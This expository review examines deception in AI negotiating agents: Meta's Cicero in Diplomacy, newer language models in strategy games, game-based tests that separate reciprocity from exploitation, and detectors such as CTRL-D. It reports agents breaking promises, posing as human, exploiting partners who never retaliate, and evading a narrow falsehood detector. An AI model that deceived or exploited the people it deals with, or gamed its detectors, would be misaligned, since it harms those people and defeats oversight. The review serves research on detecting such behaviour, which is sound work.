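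Reward training did not generally make these sellers less honest, even without the penalty. Nine of the ten versions produced fewer detected falsehoods than the model they started from. This differs from the result in *Used Car Salesbots?*, possibly because of the reward. Liao and colleagues defined the seller's best item by adding the buyer's satisfaction to the seller's profit, to represent the value of a returning customer. A seller with this reward has less to gain by misleading the buyer. Better selling did not require more of these falsehoods, since training without the penalty also raised the share of sales in which the buyer took the seller's best item from 59 to 73.5 per cent.

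The drop in falsehoods does not show whether the penalised sellers kept that gain in sales or became honest in general. The detector flagged only a few phrases with "best" or "worst", so a seller could avoid the penalty by falsely calling its apples fresher than its oranges, or by saying nothing about quality. Training against a narrow detector can teach an agent to deceive in ways the detector misses.

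A similar penalty could cover false claims about reservation prices, because the designer knows the agent's limit. If an agent with a budget of $56 said "I can go no higher" at $30, a program could compare the two figures and deduct points. Feigned interest would be harder to detect, because the agent may never make a false statement.

### Deals without a past

None of these agents remembered earlier deals, so a partner who had caught one lying could not hold it against the agent next time. Their training rewarded each negotiation separately, so they had no reason to protect a reputation. The 2026 experiments also used only language models as partners. People who negotiated with Lewis and colleagues' program often walked away from demands that a simulated partner accepted, and people might be equally unwilling to accept the newer agents' asking prices.

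Repeated dealing would make lying less attractive, but only if lies come to light. Suppose an honest negotiator gets 50 per cent of the surplus in every deal. A liar gets 70 per cent until a partner discovers a lie and 30 per cent in every later deal. If the partner discovers each lie with probability *q* and the discount factor is γ, honesty is at least as profitable when

*q* ≥ (1 − γ)/γ.

Honesty is at least as profitable as lying if the partner discovers at least one lie in nine when γ = 0.9, or two in three when γ = 0.6.

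Buyers find out the fruit's quality when they eat it, so a seller with regular customers has good reason not to lie about it. Lies about a reservation price may never come to light, because the partner sees only the final price. Someone who deals with the same agent many times might notice that its "final" offers tend to rise, but they couldn't infer a budget of $56 from a single sale at $30. Reputation could therefore deter lies about quality while lies about reservation prices remain profitable. In the board game Diplomacy, by contrast, players' next moves are public, so a broken promise soon becomes known.

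## Cicero and the question of honest play in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game set in Europe just before the First World War. Seven players, each controlling a great power, compete for 34 supply centres, and a player who holds 18 wins outright. Each turn, players talk privately in pairs, then all submit orders for their armies and fleets at the same time. Units of equal strength usually block each other, so a player who wants to advance often needs support from someone else's units. Agreements aren't binding, so a player can promise support and attack instead, but the victim can retaliate in later turns.

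Meta developed a program called Cicero to play Diplomacy with people in ordinary English. Its developers wanted it to be honest as well as successful. Other researchers have disputed how honest it was, and the dispute is hard to settle because every message could match Cicero's plans when it was sent, yet Cicero could still break its promises by changing those plans later.

### How Cicero planned and talked

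*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero's two main parts, a planner that chose moves and a language model that wrote messages. The researchers had records of 125,261 online games between people, about 40,000 of which included the players' messages.

An agent that learns only by playing copies of itself can develop habits that human allies don't share, and an earlier program of this kind did poorly with people. Cicero's planner therefore assumed that each player wants to do well but also tends to play as people do. It predicted the policy π that maximises

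*u*(π) − λ *D*(π ‖ τ),

where *u*(π) is the policy's expected value and τ is the policy of a model that imitates people, given the board and the conversation so far. *D* measures how far π departs from τ, and λ sets how much that departure counts. The probability of each action *a* is then proportional to τ(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ), where *Q*(*a*) is the action's expected value.

Suppose that people in a given position keep a promise 90 per cent of the time, and that keeping it is worth 0.5 of the final score and breaking it 0.6. With λ = 0.1, the planner assigns a 23 per cent probability to a player breaking the promise. With λ = 0.01, that probability is close to 100 per cent.

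Cicero chose its own move by maximising *Q*(*a*) + 0.003 log τ(*a*). In the example, breaking the promise raises *Q* by 0.1, while the human tendency to keep promises adds less than 0.007 to the score for keeping it. Bakhtin and colleagues deliberately set the weight λ, here 0.003, lower than the one used to predict other players, so conversations affected Cicero's expectations of others more than they affected its own moves.

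Cicero's planner learned its value estimates through reinforcement learning in games against itself. These games had no messages because simulating conversations would have taken too much computation. The planner therefore had no direct way to learn how much a broken promise would damage a partner's trust. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero did not model how its messages might affect relationships over a whole game.

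Before writing a message, the language model received an "intent", which consisted of the moves Cicero currently planned for itself and moves for the recipient. For the recipient, Cicero chose whichever plausible moves would benefit Cicero most. To teach the language model to match its words to an intent, the researchers needed to know what the people in their records had intended. They inferred this with another model, which they trained after removing the 5 per cent of turns that looked most dishonest. According to the supplement by Bakhtin and colleagues, a turn looked dishonest if a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" seemed likely to follow it.

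The intent also included moves for future turns, but the planner chose only those for the current turn. The later moves came from a model that imitated people, so a promise about next year was based only on a guess at what a person would do.

Finally, filters rejected many of the drafts. Sixteen classifiers looked for nonsense. Another filter removed messages that seemed to contradict the planned moves, and in a small test it caught 65 per cent of such messages. A third filter removed messages that would lower Cicero's expected score, for instance by warning a player of an attack. Cicero's designers thus mostly built in its honesty, whereas the Q-learning trustees became honest because honesty earned them more reward. The design also allowed Cicero to withhold the truth when telling it would lower its expected score.

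### Forty games with people who did not know

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes for negotiation in each turn. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top tenth of participants who played more than one game, and came second among the 19 who played at least five.

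The league's rules gave players reasons both to cooperate and to betray. Unless someone won outright, the game ended after the year 1908, and each player's score was proportional to the square of their number of supply centres. A player with ten centres therefore scored four times as much as one with five. Players knew in advance when the last turn would come, as in the finite games in the first section. They could not see each other's usernames, so a late betrayal was unlikely to damage the betrayer's reputation in the next game.

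The website told users that it took part in AI research, but nobody told Cicero's opponents that they were facing a program in these games. Bakhtin and colleagues wanted to test whether Cicero could pass as human and expected disclosure to change how people treated it. In their earlier experiments without messages, some players had tried to identify the program to attack it. The researchers told participants afterwards and asked for permission to publish their conversations. One player had mentioned a suspicion after a game, but no message during play suggested that anyone thought Cicero was a program.

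### Largely honest, or an expert liar

Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that Cicero was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". According to *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, Mike Lewis, one of the developers, wrote that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab" but sometimes changed its mind. The team's Reddit account, MetaAI_Official, likewise said that Cicero did not intentionally lie but might not follow through on what it had discussed. Noam Brown, another developer, made a weaker claim. Screenshot's *Meta's new AI can deceive and beat humans* quotes him as saying that the team filtered out "the most extreme forms of deception" and that Cicero would sometimes strategically leave out information.

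Peter Park and colleagues examined the game records for their 2023 survey, *AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions*, and called Cicero "an expert liar". In one game, Cicero agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, then proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. In another, playing as Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the person playing Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to betray it. In a third case, Cicero broke down for ten minutes and later explained its absence by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

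Some of these examples are weaker evidence of deception than others. The girlfriend message was false and may have helped Cicero pass as human. But the intents that guided the language model contained only moves on the board, so inventing a girlfriend was not part of a plan. The model had learned to write like online players, some of whom could truthfully send such a message. Cicero's explanation to Russia is also weak evidence about its motive, because the language model was poor at explaining the reasons for complex moves. Comparing a promise about moves with the moves Cicero was planning at the time gives better evidence.

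### Three messages about the North Sea

Park and colleagues' main example of premeditated deception comes from a game in which Cicero played France. Cicero first discussed an advance into the North Sea with Germany, then promised England support there. It then told Germany to go ahead, remarking that England thought it had Cicero's support. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero could not have just changed its mind, because it had planned the attack with Germany before promising England support.

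The essay *We need to talk about Cicero* considers whether each message could nevertheless have been sincere. Cicero did not need a settled plan to betray England when it first asked Germany which of them should advance. When it then promised to support England, it might have planned to do so, since it recalculated its plan every time it sent or received a message. It might have dropped that plan by the time it wrote to Germany again. Its remark about England would then have accurately described what England believed because of a promise Cicero no longer planned to keep.

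This reading is possible, but if Cicero did intend an attack at the start, it requires two quick reversals. The essay calls the reading absurd as an account of deception, and argues for judging deception by whether messages and moves together look strategically deceptive and harm another player.

The language model was supposed to receive the move that Cicero planned. If Cicero never intended to support England, the model must have written a promise that contradicted the plan, and the filter must have missed it. That could easily happen, since the filter missed about a third of such messages in testing. "Premeditated" suggests that the planner chose a false promise for its effect on England, but this kind of error would not mean that it did.

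The filter for expected value complicates this defence. If Cicero was planning to attack England, the filter would tend to reject a draft that warned England, because the warning would lower Cicero's expected score, but it could pass a draft that falsely reassured England. Mistakes that helped Cicero were therefore more likely to survive than mistakes that harmed it. Even a false promise that the language model produced by accident could have passed the filter because it helped Cicero.

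Determining which account is correct would require the intents Cicero held when it sent each message. But under either account, England still had a false belief after the last message to Germany, and Cicero benefited from it. The essay compares this to someone who agrees to share a flat and then accepts a job in another town. That person has changed their mind, but an honest person would promptly tell the prospective flatmate. Cicero had no rule requiring it to correct a promise when its plan changed, and its filters discouraged such corrections.

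### How sincere messages can add up to unreliable play

Cicero sent and received an average of 292 messages per game, or about 18 per turn if a game lasted all 16 movement turns. Suppose each recalculation had a 2 per cent chance of dropping a promised move, and Cicero never returned to a dropped move. A promise made at the start of the turn would survive 18 recalculations with probability 0.98¹⁸, or about 0.70. Cicero would then break about three in ten of these promises, even though it planned to keep each one when it made it. The 2 per cent figure is only illustrative, but the calculation shows why checking each message against the current plan does not guarantee that Cicero will keep its promises.

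The writer Gwern, quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, suggested that Cicero's planner might also favour sincere agreements that later create opportunities for betrayal. Suppose Cicero can ally with either Germany or England, and would honestly intend to keep either agreement this turn. If allying with England is likely to leave English supply centres undefended two turns later, the expected gain from capturing them may make that alliance look more valuable. Cicero would then choose England without planning any particular betrayal, and attack when the opportunity came. Gwern concluded that honesty is "a system-level property, not a part-level property".

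Nobody has shown that this happened in Cicero's games. It is plausible because the planner's value estimates included future gains on the board, but the planner was trained without messages, which would have limited what it could learn about winning trust through talk.

### Comparing Cicero with people

Examples from selected games cannot show whether Cicero deceived people more often than people deceived each other. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, compared Cicero with human players in 24 new games. Each game had two to four people, recruited from Diplomacy forums, and copies of Cicero filled the other places. Unlike the people who played Cicero in Meta's games, these players knew in advance that they would face a program. Cicero won 20 of the games.

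Before each negotiation, people entered their planned moves, and the researchers recorded Cicero's. People also labelled each message they sent as true, neutral or a lie, and marked any message they received that they thought was a lie. The definition of a lie was broad and included hedging about an alliance.

To compare people with Cicero, which did not label its messages, the researchers trained a program to extract proposed moves from text. They had annotated 8,878 passages from earlier games in a notation for who will do what. The program counted a broken commitment when a player said they would make a move and then did not order it. It counted successful persuasion when a player ordered a move that someone had suggested and that they had not originally planned.

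| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.6% | 7.0% |
| People to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| People to people | 1.5% | 21.1% |

By this measure, Cicero broke commitments to people about half as often as people broke commitments to each other. The rates are low because most messages did not contain a definite commitment. They are also uncertain, because only about half of the broken commitments the program flagged were real, and it missed nearly three in ten of the real ones. The program could not detect a false promise of a general alliance or follow a plan through a long conversation. A broken commitment also does not show whether the player lied or changed plans, so the comparison cannot settle what happened in the North Sea. The comparison does make "expert liar"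 a poor description of Cicero's play overall.

People nevertheless suspected Cicero more, marking 14.4 per cent of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of messages from other people. But they detected only five of the 45 lies that people admitted telling each other. They may have distrusted Cicero because they recognised it as a program, which they could do fairly reliably by the end of a game.

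People also lied more to Cicero than to each other, labelling 273 of their messages to it as lies, compared with 45 of their messages to people. Wongkamjan and colleagues divide both counts by all the messages people sent, which gives 3.7 and 0.6 per cent. But people sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to each other. Dividing each count by the messages sent to that kind of recipient gives about 5.3 and 2.0 per cent, a smaller relative difference but still a large one.

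Players' knowledge of Cicero may also explain part of its weakness at persuasion. They might reject a suggestion from a suspected program that they would have accepted from a person, so Cicero may have been more persuasive in Meta's anonymous league. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, attributed Cicero's success mainly to its knowledge of good moves. In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), May said it "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous".

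A separate experiment by Wongkamjan and colleagues supports this. They ran 180 games, each between seven copies of Cicero, only three of which could send messages. The most effective form of communication gained only 0.2 more supply centres than sending random messages from old games, a difference that could have been due to chance, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 more. These results suggest that Cicero might have won the North Sea game without deceiving anyone, although Park and colleagues say that repeated deception helped it win by a wide margin. Messages may matter more against people, since Cicero was hard to persuade.

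### Negotiation tactics and newer models

Lying is only a small part of negotiation in Diplomacy. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) examined about 4,000 games between people for eight tactics: discussing moves, sharing information about others, giving reasons, building rapport, apologising, complimenting, reassuring and expressing personal thoughts. The researchers used a language model to label the messages, after comparing several models' labels with their own on 128 messages.

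Players who used any of the eight tactics in a given year tended to gain more supply centres that year. The correlation was strongest for discussing moves (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20). Both are modest, since a correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in gains. Eventual winners also used the tactics more than losers did, even when they held the same number of centres. The tactics may not have caused the gains, however. Players who wrote more also used more of every tactic, and skilled players may both negotiate more and choose better moves.

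Li and colleagues then had three language models, the largest with 24 billion parameters, write replies in 1,000 situations from these games. All three gave less reassurance and expressed fewer personal thoughts than people did. Training them on 18,420 human messages brought their tactics somewhat closer to people's. The researchers chose messages from periods when the sender gained supply centres, without checking whether the sender had been honest. Some of the reassurance may therefore have come just before a betrayal, and a model trained on it could learn to reassure players before betraying them. Meta had tried to reduce this risk for Cicero by removing the turns that looked most dishonest. The researchers did not test whether the newly trained models kept their word or won more games.

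General language models can now play whole games of Diplomacy without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) tested models against each other and report that promises, scheming and betrayal appeared. In one experiment, a model played Turkey when every other power considered it an enemy, and was told to improve these relationships by a particular method. Lying and sincere apology worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. The experiment shows that the models could lie effectively when told to, but it did not test whether they would choose to. Mistral-Small, a small model, played all the other powers, so the result may reflect its particular weaknesses.

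Good relationships may also have restrained OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest players. It kept other players friendly even as its forces grew, but finished barely ahead of another model, Kimi-K2. When the researchers removed all messages, o3's lead became much larger. They suggest that o3 had been reluctant to take territory from its allies. If so, it was influenced more by its promises than Cicero was, although the experiment did not compare the two programs.

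Reinforcement learning could change how such models negotiate. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) hypothesizes that agents offer more explicit exchanges and formal non-aggression pacts as training progresses. Such promises are easier to check, though not necessarily more reliable. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses one of Cicero's models to identify proposals that are likely to be deceptive.

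May's description of Cicero as a weak deceiver should not be applied to current models. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had such models play many matches of Blood on the Clocktower, a game in which a secret evil team must mislead everyone else. The models coordinated secret schemes and improvised bluffs, though Patel saw limits in their long-term strategy. Like the models in Duffy and colleagues' matches, they played only each other, so the results don't show how well they would deceive people.

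### When the rules allow lying

Anyone who plays Diplomacy accepts that other players may lie. A false promise can be good play, much like a bluff in poker, and it harms nobody outside the game. On this view, Cicero's deception would be a skill rather than a defect. *We need to talk about Cicero* largely accepts this, but criticises Meta for describing Cicero as honest even though it left false promises uncorrected.

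Breaking a promise in Diplomacy does not make a program dangerous elsewhere. But Cicero's developers set out to make it honest, and whether they succeeded depends on what they meant by honesty, not on the game's rules. Cicero mostly met the standard of sending messages that matched its current plan. In an expert review of 126 messages before filtering, 93 per cent were consistent with that plan. If the developers also wanted other players to be able to rely on what Cicero said, they needed a stronger standard, such as requiring it to keep its promises or to say when it no longer intended to.

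Players' consent to being deceived also has limits. They had agreed to play with people who might lie about their plans for the North Sea, but not necessarily with a program that would pretend to have a girlfriend. That message was about who they were playing with, which they might reasonably have expected to know.

The developers also gave different reasons for making Cicero honest. Andrew Goff, a three-time Diplomacy world champion on the team, said that Cicero got "clearly better results when it is honest". Adam Lerer, another member, said that they had abandoned deception partly because Cicero was bad at judging how much a lie would damage future cooperation. Both comments appear in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, and they are compatible, because an agent that cannot judge when a lie will help it may do better by not lying at all. But this would make honesty the better strategy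 only for an agent with Cicero's limitations. A planner that could predict how each lie would affect later cooperation might find some that improved its results, particularly near the end of an anonymous game.

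## Testing behaviour by changing the game

Records of Cicero's games show which promises it broke, but not what would have made it keep them. A tester who can see only an agent's moves can learn more by changing only one feature of the game. If the agent cooperates just as much after the change, its cooperation probably did not depend on that feature.

The table lists five such changes and the behaviour to expect after each from an agent that reciprocates, one that protects its reputation, and one that builds trust to exploit it.

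| Change | Reciprocity | Reputation-seeking | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce the last round | Still answers cooperation with cooperation | Defects in the last round | Defects in the last round or earlier |
| Hide the agent's record from others | No change | Cooperates less | Cooperates less |
| Bring in a new partner who knows nothing of the agent | Cooperates, then copies the new partner | Builds a good record again | Builds trust again, then betrays it |
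| Bring in a partner who always cooperates | Keeps cooperating | Keeps cooperating while someone might react | Defects once it finds that nobody retaliates |
| Raise the stakes for one round | No change | Defects if the gain exceeds the value of future trust | Defects, perhaps after extra generosity |

The last two columns are similar because an agent has to earn trust before it can exploit it. To separate them, the tester usually also needs to know how much the partner lost.

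### Announcing or hiding the last round

*Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó) compared prisoner's dilemmas that continued at random with games of fixed length. The prospect of further rounds significantly reduced opportunistic play by human participants.

A player who stops cooperating in a known last round may have been cooperating only for future gains, or may be a sincere reciprocator who expects their partner to defect. Reuben and Suetens (2011), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, separated these explanations by having one player move second. In the main version of their experiment, 30 pairs played a prisoner's dilemma that continued after each round with probability 0.6. The second mover chose in advance how to respond to cooperation and to defection, both if the round was the last and if it was not. Expectations about the first mover could not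 affect these choices, since each was a response to a specified move.

Second movers chose to defect unconditionally 44 per cent of the time. In 33 per cent of cases they reciprocated only if the game would continue, and in 6 per cent they reciprocated in the last round too. Reputation-building therefore accounted for most of their cooperation. The trust game already has this structure, because the trustee sees the investment before deciding what to return.

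Hiding when a game will end does not completely remove end-game play. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2022) found that people in games with a random, unknown end appeared to "snipe", or defect in the round they guessed would be the last, and did so more as they gained experience. If an agent snipes too, a comparison of hidden and announced endings will understate how much its cooperation depends on the future. *SODE* (2026), a set of tests for language-model agents, records the round in which each agent first defects and checks whether that round comes earlier in successive games, which would suggest that the agents are learning to anticipate the end.

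A result in which nothing changes is harder to interpret. The Q-learners in *Decoding trust* saw only the previous round's moves, so announcing a last round could not have affected them. In such a test they would have looked like reciprocators, although they had learned to cooperate only because their training gave future reward a large weight. Retraining them with a smaller discount factor would reveal this, but testing the finished agents would not.

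Language models may also fail to respond to changes in a game because they do not reason ahead. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), smaller models gave the same response whether or not the game had a known end. A model with 32 billion parameters cooperated more when the end was uncertain, but did not defect more as a known end approached.

Larger models vary widely. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, told 25 models how many rounds they would play. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 per cent of the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the tenth, compared with the 10 to 20 per cent that Affonso gives for people. Affonso suggests that Opus treats cooperation as valuable in itself, but acknowledges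 that it may not be inclined to apply backward induction here.

Opus's cooperation rate, almost 100 per cent in the first round, may have fallen entirely in response to its partners' defections rather than because the game was ending. The strongest models played against fixed strategies, some of which defected often, and Opus cooperated after only 4.5 per cent of its partners' defections. A clearer measure of the end-game effect would count only final rounds played just after the partner had cooperated.

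Testers can also be wrong about what their agents knew. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) correct their own earlier report in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*. They had compared models' cooperation with the prediction for a game with a known end, but the prompts gave only the current round number. The models' steady cooperation through round 15 was therefore no evidence that they had ignored the end. Pechon-Elkins and Chun also found that their software had replaced some models' empty answers with fixed moves.

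### An invented example

Suppose a tester runs 200 trust games, each with a different investor, and announces the end in 100 of them, chosen at random. A script makes the same investment in every final round, because people might otherwise invest less when they know the game is ending. In these invented results, the trustee repays in 80 of the 100 final rounds when the end is hidden and in 10 of the 100 when it is announced.

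The difference is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.80 × 0.20/100 + 0.10 × 0.90/100) = √0.0025 = 0.05.

A 95 per cent interval is 0.70 ± 1.96 × 0.05, or about 0.60 to 0.80. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain the difference.

This calculation treats the 200 games as independent. If only 20 investors took part, ten in each condition, and each played ten games, results from the same investor could be correlated. A correlation of 0.2 would make the variance 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large, which would raise the standard error to about 0.08 and widen the interval to roughly 0.54 to 0.86.

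The result shows that the trustee's repayments depend on future rounds, but it does not show harm. People also defect near the end of a game. In Reuben and Suetens's main experiment, second movers cooperated in response to cooperation 48 per cent of the time when the game would continue and 21 per cent of the time in the last round. An investor who expects a last-round betrayal like MAX's can also avoid the loss by keeping the money.

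### Hiding the record or changing the partner

Anonymity removes the benefit of a good reputation without ending the game. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2017), in *Evidence for strategic cooperation in humans*, told some players that the others in their group would find out how they had behaved. This raised initial cooperation from 17 to 50 per cent. Players learned nothing during the game about payoffs or others' choices, so learning cannot explain the difference. However, many people played as though they did not understand the game, and including them obscured the effect.

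A program can fail this test in a similar way if its input doesn't indicate whether others can see its record, because it then cannot respond to being anonymous. The tester should also avoid hiding too much. In McKee and colleagues' human experiment, anonymity also hid the other players' records, which a reciprocator needs to respond to those players.

When a tester replaces an agent's partner, the agent loses what it had learned about the old partner, and the new partner knows nothing about the agent. The tester can separate these two effects by giving some new partners the agent's full record and others a blank one. An agent that protects its reputation should behave as before with partners who have seen its record, and start building a new reputation with the others. If its earnings fall even with partners who have seen its record, it may have been exploiting habits particular to the old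 partner.

The agent may also expect different behaviour from a stranger. Reuben and Suetens point out that conditional cooperators will cooperate less with changing partners if they think strangers are less cooperative, even if they don't care about their own reputation. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that the partner's reputation, strategy and emotional expressions all influenced how much language models cooperated. The new partner therefore needs the same description and opening moves as the old one.

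### A partner who always cooperates

An agent that cooperates only to avoid retaliation has no reason to cooperate with a partner who never retaliates. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) presents a benchmark that pairs trained agents with unfamiliar partners, some of whom cooperate unconditionally. Agents meeting these partners "will do well by defecting", so a high score can indicate exploitation. In other scenarios, the partners cooperate until someone defects against them and then retaliate. An agent that defects only against the unconditional cooperators is adjusting its behaviour to whether its partner will retaliate, while one that defects against both kinds may just be a habitual defector.

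An agent first has to find out what kind of partner it is facing. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) notes that an agent would not know at the start that its partners were unconditional cooperators. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) follows this process in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. The model played 30-round prisoner's dilemmas, knowing only that the game would probably continue after each round. In one game against a partner who always cooperated, it cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, that would earn the model 136 points and its partner 21, whereas steady cooperation would have earned them 90 each. Across 50 games against such partners, the model defected more as it became better at identifying the partner.

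The same model also defected by mistake. Against tit-for-tat, it often reached the wrong conclusion about its partner's strategy. As mutual defections accumulated, it increasingly believed that the partner always defected, and it kept defecting when cooperation would have earned it a higher payoff. A tester who saw only these defections might think the model was exploiting a cooperative partner, when it was also lowering its own payoff.

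An agent that keeps cooperating may never have tried defecting. If the agent is a program, the tester can override one of its moves so that it defects and observes that its partner still cooperates. A reciprocator should then go back to cooperating, while an agent that cooperated only to avoid retaliation should begin to defect.

Some people would fail this test too, especially with a machine as the partner. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* found that people's tendency to cooperate less with partners they know are machines differs between cultures, so a single group of participants cannot show how people in general treat a cooperative partner.

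With language models, the wording of the instructions can affect behaviour as much as the partner does. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun reworded a bluffing game, GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate rose from 8 per cent to at least 65 per cent, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59 per cent. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) describes how to check for this in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma by keeping the payoffs the same and varying the model's persona, the framing of the instructions and the format of the game history.

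### Raising the stakes once

Ahmadi and colleagues illustrate deception with the "pool shark", who plays badly until an opponent agrees to play for money and then plays well. The opponent can't detect this from the early games, because the shark has no incentive to win until the stakes rise. A tester can create such an incentive by making one round worth much more than the others.

Take the trustee from the first section, who earns 1 for honouring trust and 2 for betraying it, after which the investor never trusts again. If one round is worth *k* times as much as usual, honouring trust is worth *k* + γ/(1 − γ) and betrayal is worth 2*k*. A selfish trustee should therefore honour trust as long as

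*k* ≤ γ/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, a trustee should keep its word until the stakes are more than nine times as high as usual. The stakes at which it breaks its word indicate how much it values the future. A trustee that keeps its word at four times the usual stakes and betrays at anything higher is behaving as if γ were 0.8. One that never betrays may be committed to honesty, or the tester may not have raised the stakes enough.

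The size of the payoffs may affect an agent for other reasons. Affonso cites evidence that language models' cooperation varies with the stakes, and a small neural network may behave erratically when given numbers outside the range it was trained on. A useful control is to multiply the payoffs in *every* round by the same amount. This scales the rewards for honesty and betrayal equally, so a selfish trustee's best choice stays the same. If the agent still changes its behaviour, it is responding to the size of the numbers and not to a special opportunity.

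An unannounced increase in the stakes shows whether the agent will take an opportunity, but not whether it was preparing for one. If the tester announces the high-stakes round in advance, and the agent becomes unusually generous beforehand and then betrays its partner, that is much stronger evidence of exploitation. The test works best once per partner, because people who have been betrayed at high stakes will play differently next time.

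### Scoring offers by what the recipient could lose

All these tests require control over the game. A Diplomacy player who receives an offer doesn't have that control, but can ask what would happen if the other player broke their word. *Should I Trust You?* automates this with a method called CTRL-D, which extracts the proposed moves from a message and uses Cicero's value function to estimate each player's future reward under different combinations of moves.

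Let *R* be the recipient's estimated reward and *S* the sender's. The recipient can follow the proposal or stick to their own plan, and the sender can keep the promise or betray it. CTRL-D calculates three numbers:

Bait = *R*(follow, keep) − *R*(own plan, keep)

Switch = *R*(follow, keep) − *R*(follow, betray)

Edge = *S*(follow, betray) − *S*(own plan, betray)

Bait is how attractive the offer looks if the sender is honest. Switch is how much the recipient loses if they follow it and the sender breaks the promise. Edge is how much a treacherous sender gains if the recipient follows it. In an invented example, the recipient would get 0.30 by following an honest proposal, 0.20 by ignoring it and 0.12 by following a false one, so bait is 0.10 and switch is 0.18. If a treacherous sender would get 0.25 when the recipient follows and 0.18 otherwise, edge is 0.07. A small neural network combines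 these three values with the text of the message to judge whether the offer is deceptive.

The researchers tested CTRL-D on 1,000 messages from games between people, who had marked 80 of the messages as lies.

| Method | Precision (share of flagged messages that were lies) | Recall (share of lies flagged) |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 0.950 | 0.238 |
| Llama 3.1, judging each message directly | 0.095 | 0.551 |
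| Llama 3.1, comparing promises with predicted moves | 0.147 | 0.065 |

CTRL-D flagged 20 messages, of which 19 were lies. The language model that judged messages directly caught over half the lies, but it flagged 45.5 per cent of all messages. Its precision was barely better than the 0.08 expected from flagging messages at random.

The precision of 0.950 comes from only 20 flagged messages, so its 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.75 to almost 1. On a larger collection that included Cicero's games, human reviewers agreed with 72.7 per cent of CTRL-D's flags. They compared promises with the sender's final orders, so a sincere promise that the sender later dropped would also have counted as deception. Nobody had labelled the lies in this collection, so recall is unknown.

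The low recall is a serious limitation because the researchers aimed to catch as many possible lies as they could. Of the 61 lies CTRL-D missed, 41 contained no proposal that it could evaluate. These included false excuses and pretended loyalty. Correcting the extracted proposals by hand raised recall only to 0.300.

Its one false alarm came when Germany kept its word on an offer to Russia that it could have profited from breaking. Bait, switch and edge measure only the opportunity for deception, which an honest player may often have. These scores also depend on Cicero's estimates of what each position is worth, which may be wrong for players whose style differs from Cicero's.

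### Auditing the person's choices

A different approach is to look for signs of manipulation in the person's behaviour. George and colleagues fitted a recurrent neural network with only four hidden units to people's choices. With a network this small, researchers can work out where a person's preference would settle if the same event, such as choosing one option without reward, kept happening. They call this level a fixed point.

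In a two-option bandit task, people repeatedly choose between two options that sometimes give a reward. When an adversarial program controlled the rewards, this no-reward fixed point moved from −0.24 to +1.11. If these numbers are the log-odds of choosing one particular option, the probability of choosing it rose from about 44 to 75 per cent. The program had changed where people's preferences settled, not just their choices on particular turns. In a go/no-go task, where people must respond to one signal and hold back at another, the fixed point for the "no-go" signal also changed sign, from −2.81 to +1.32.

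The proposed audit fits the network to a user's record of choices, finds the fixed point and flags it if it has drifted outside the range found under ordinary conditions. George and colleagues report that people's fixed points before any manipulation predicted their susceptibility to it (correlation −0.60). Such predictions could help protect vulnerable users, but a manipulator with the same records could use them to find those users.

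George and colleagues tested the audit on these two tasks but not on social games, where it would face two further problems. A ten-round trust game provides only ten choices per person, compared with 100 in Dezfouli and colleagues' two-squares task. People should also change their behaviour when a partner proves trustworthy. The trustee FAIR led people to invest more by sharing the proceeds, and an audit that looked only for drift might flag it along with MAX. The range of ordinary behaviour would have to come from people playing with a variety of honest and selfish partners, and even then drift would show only that a partner had influenced people, not that it had harmed them.

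### Harm compared with which partner?

To say that an agent harmed someone, a tester has to say how that person would have done otherwise. Suppose an investor receives 20 units in each of ten rounds and finishes with 205 units after playing with an agent. Affonso reports that people in trust games typically send about half their money as investors and return about 37 per cent of the tripled sum as trustees. With such a trustee, an investor who sends 10 units per round would finish with 10 × (10 + 0.37 × 30) = 211 units.

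| Alternative | Investor's total | Effect of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Never investing | 200 | 5 units better off |
| Investing half with a typical human trustee | 211 | 6 units worse off |
| Investing everything with a trustee who returns half | 300 | 95 units worse off |

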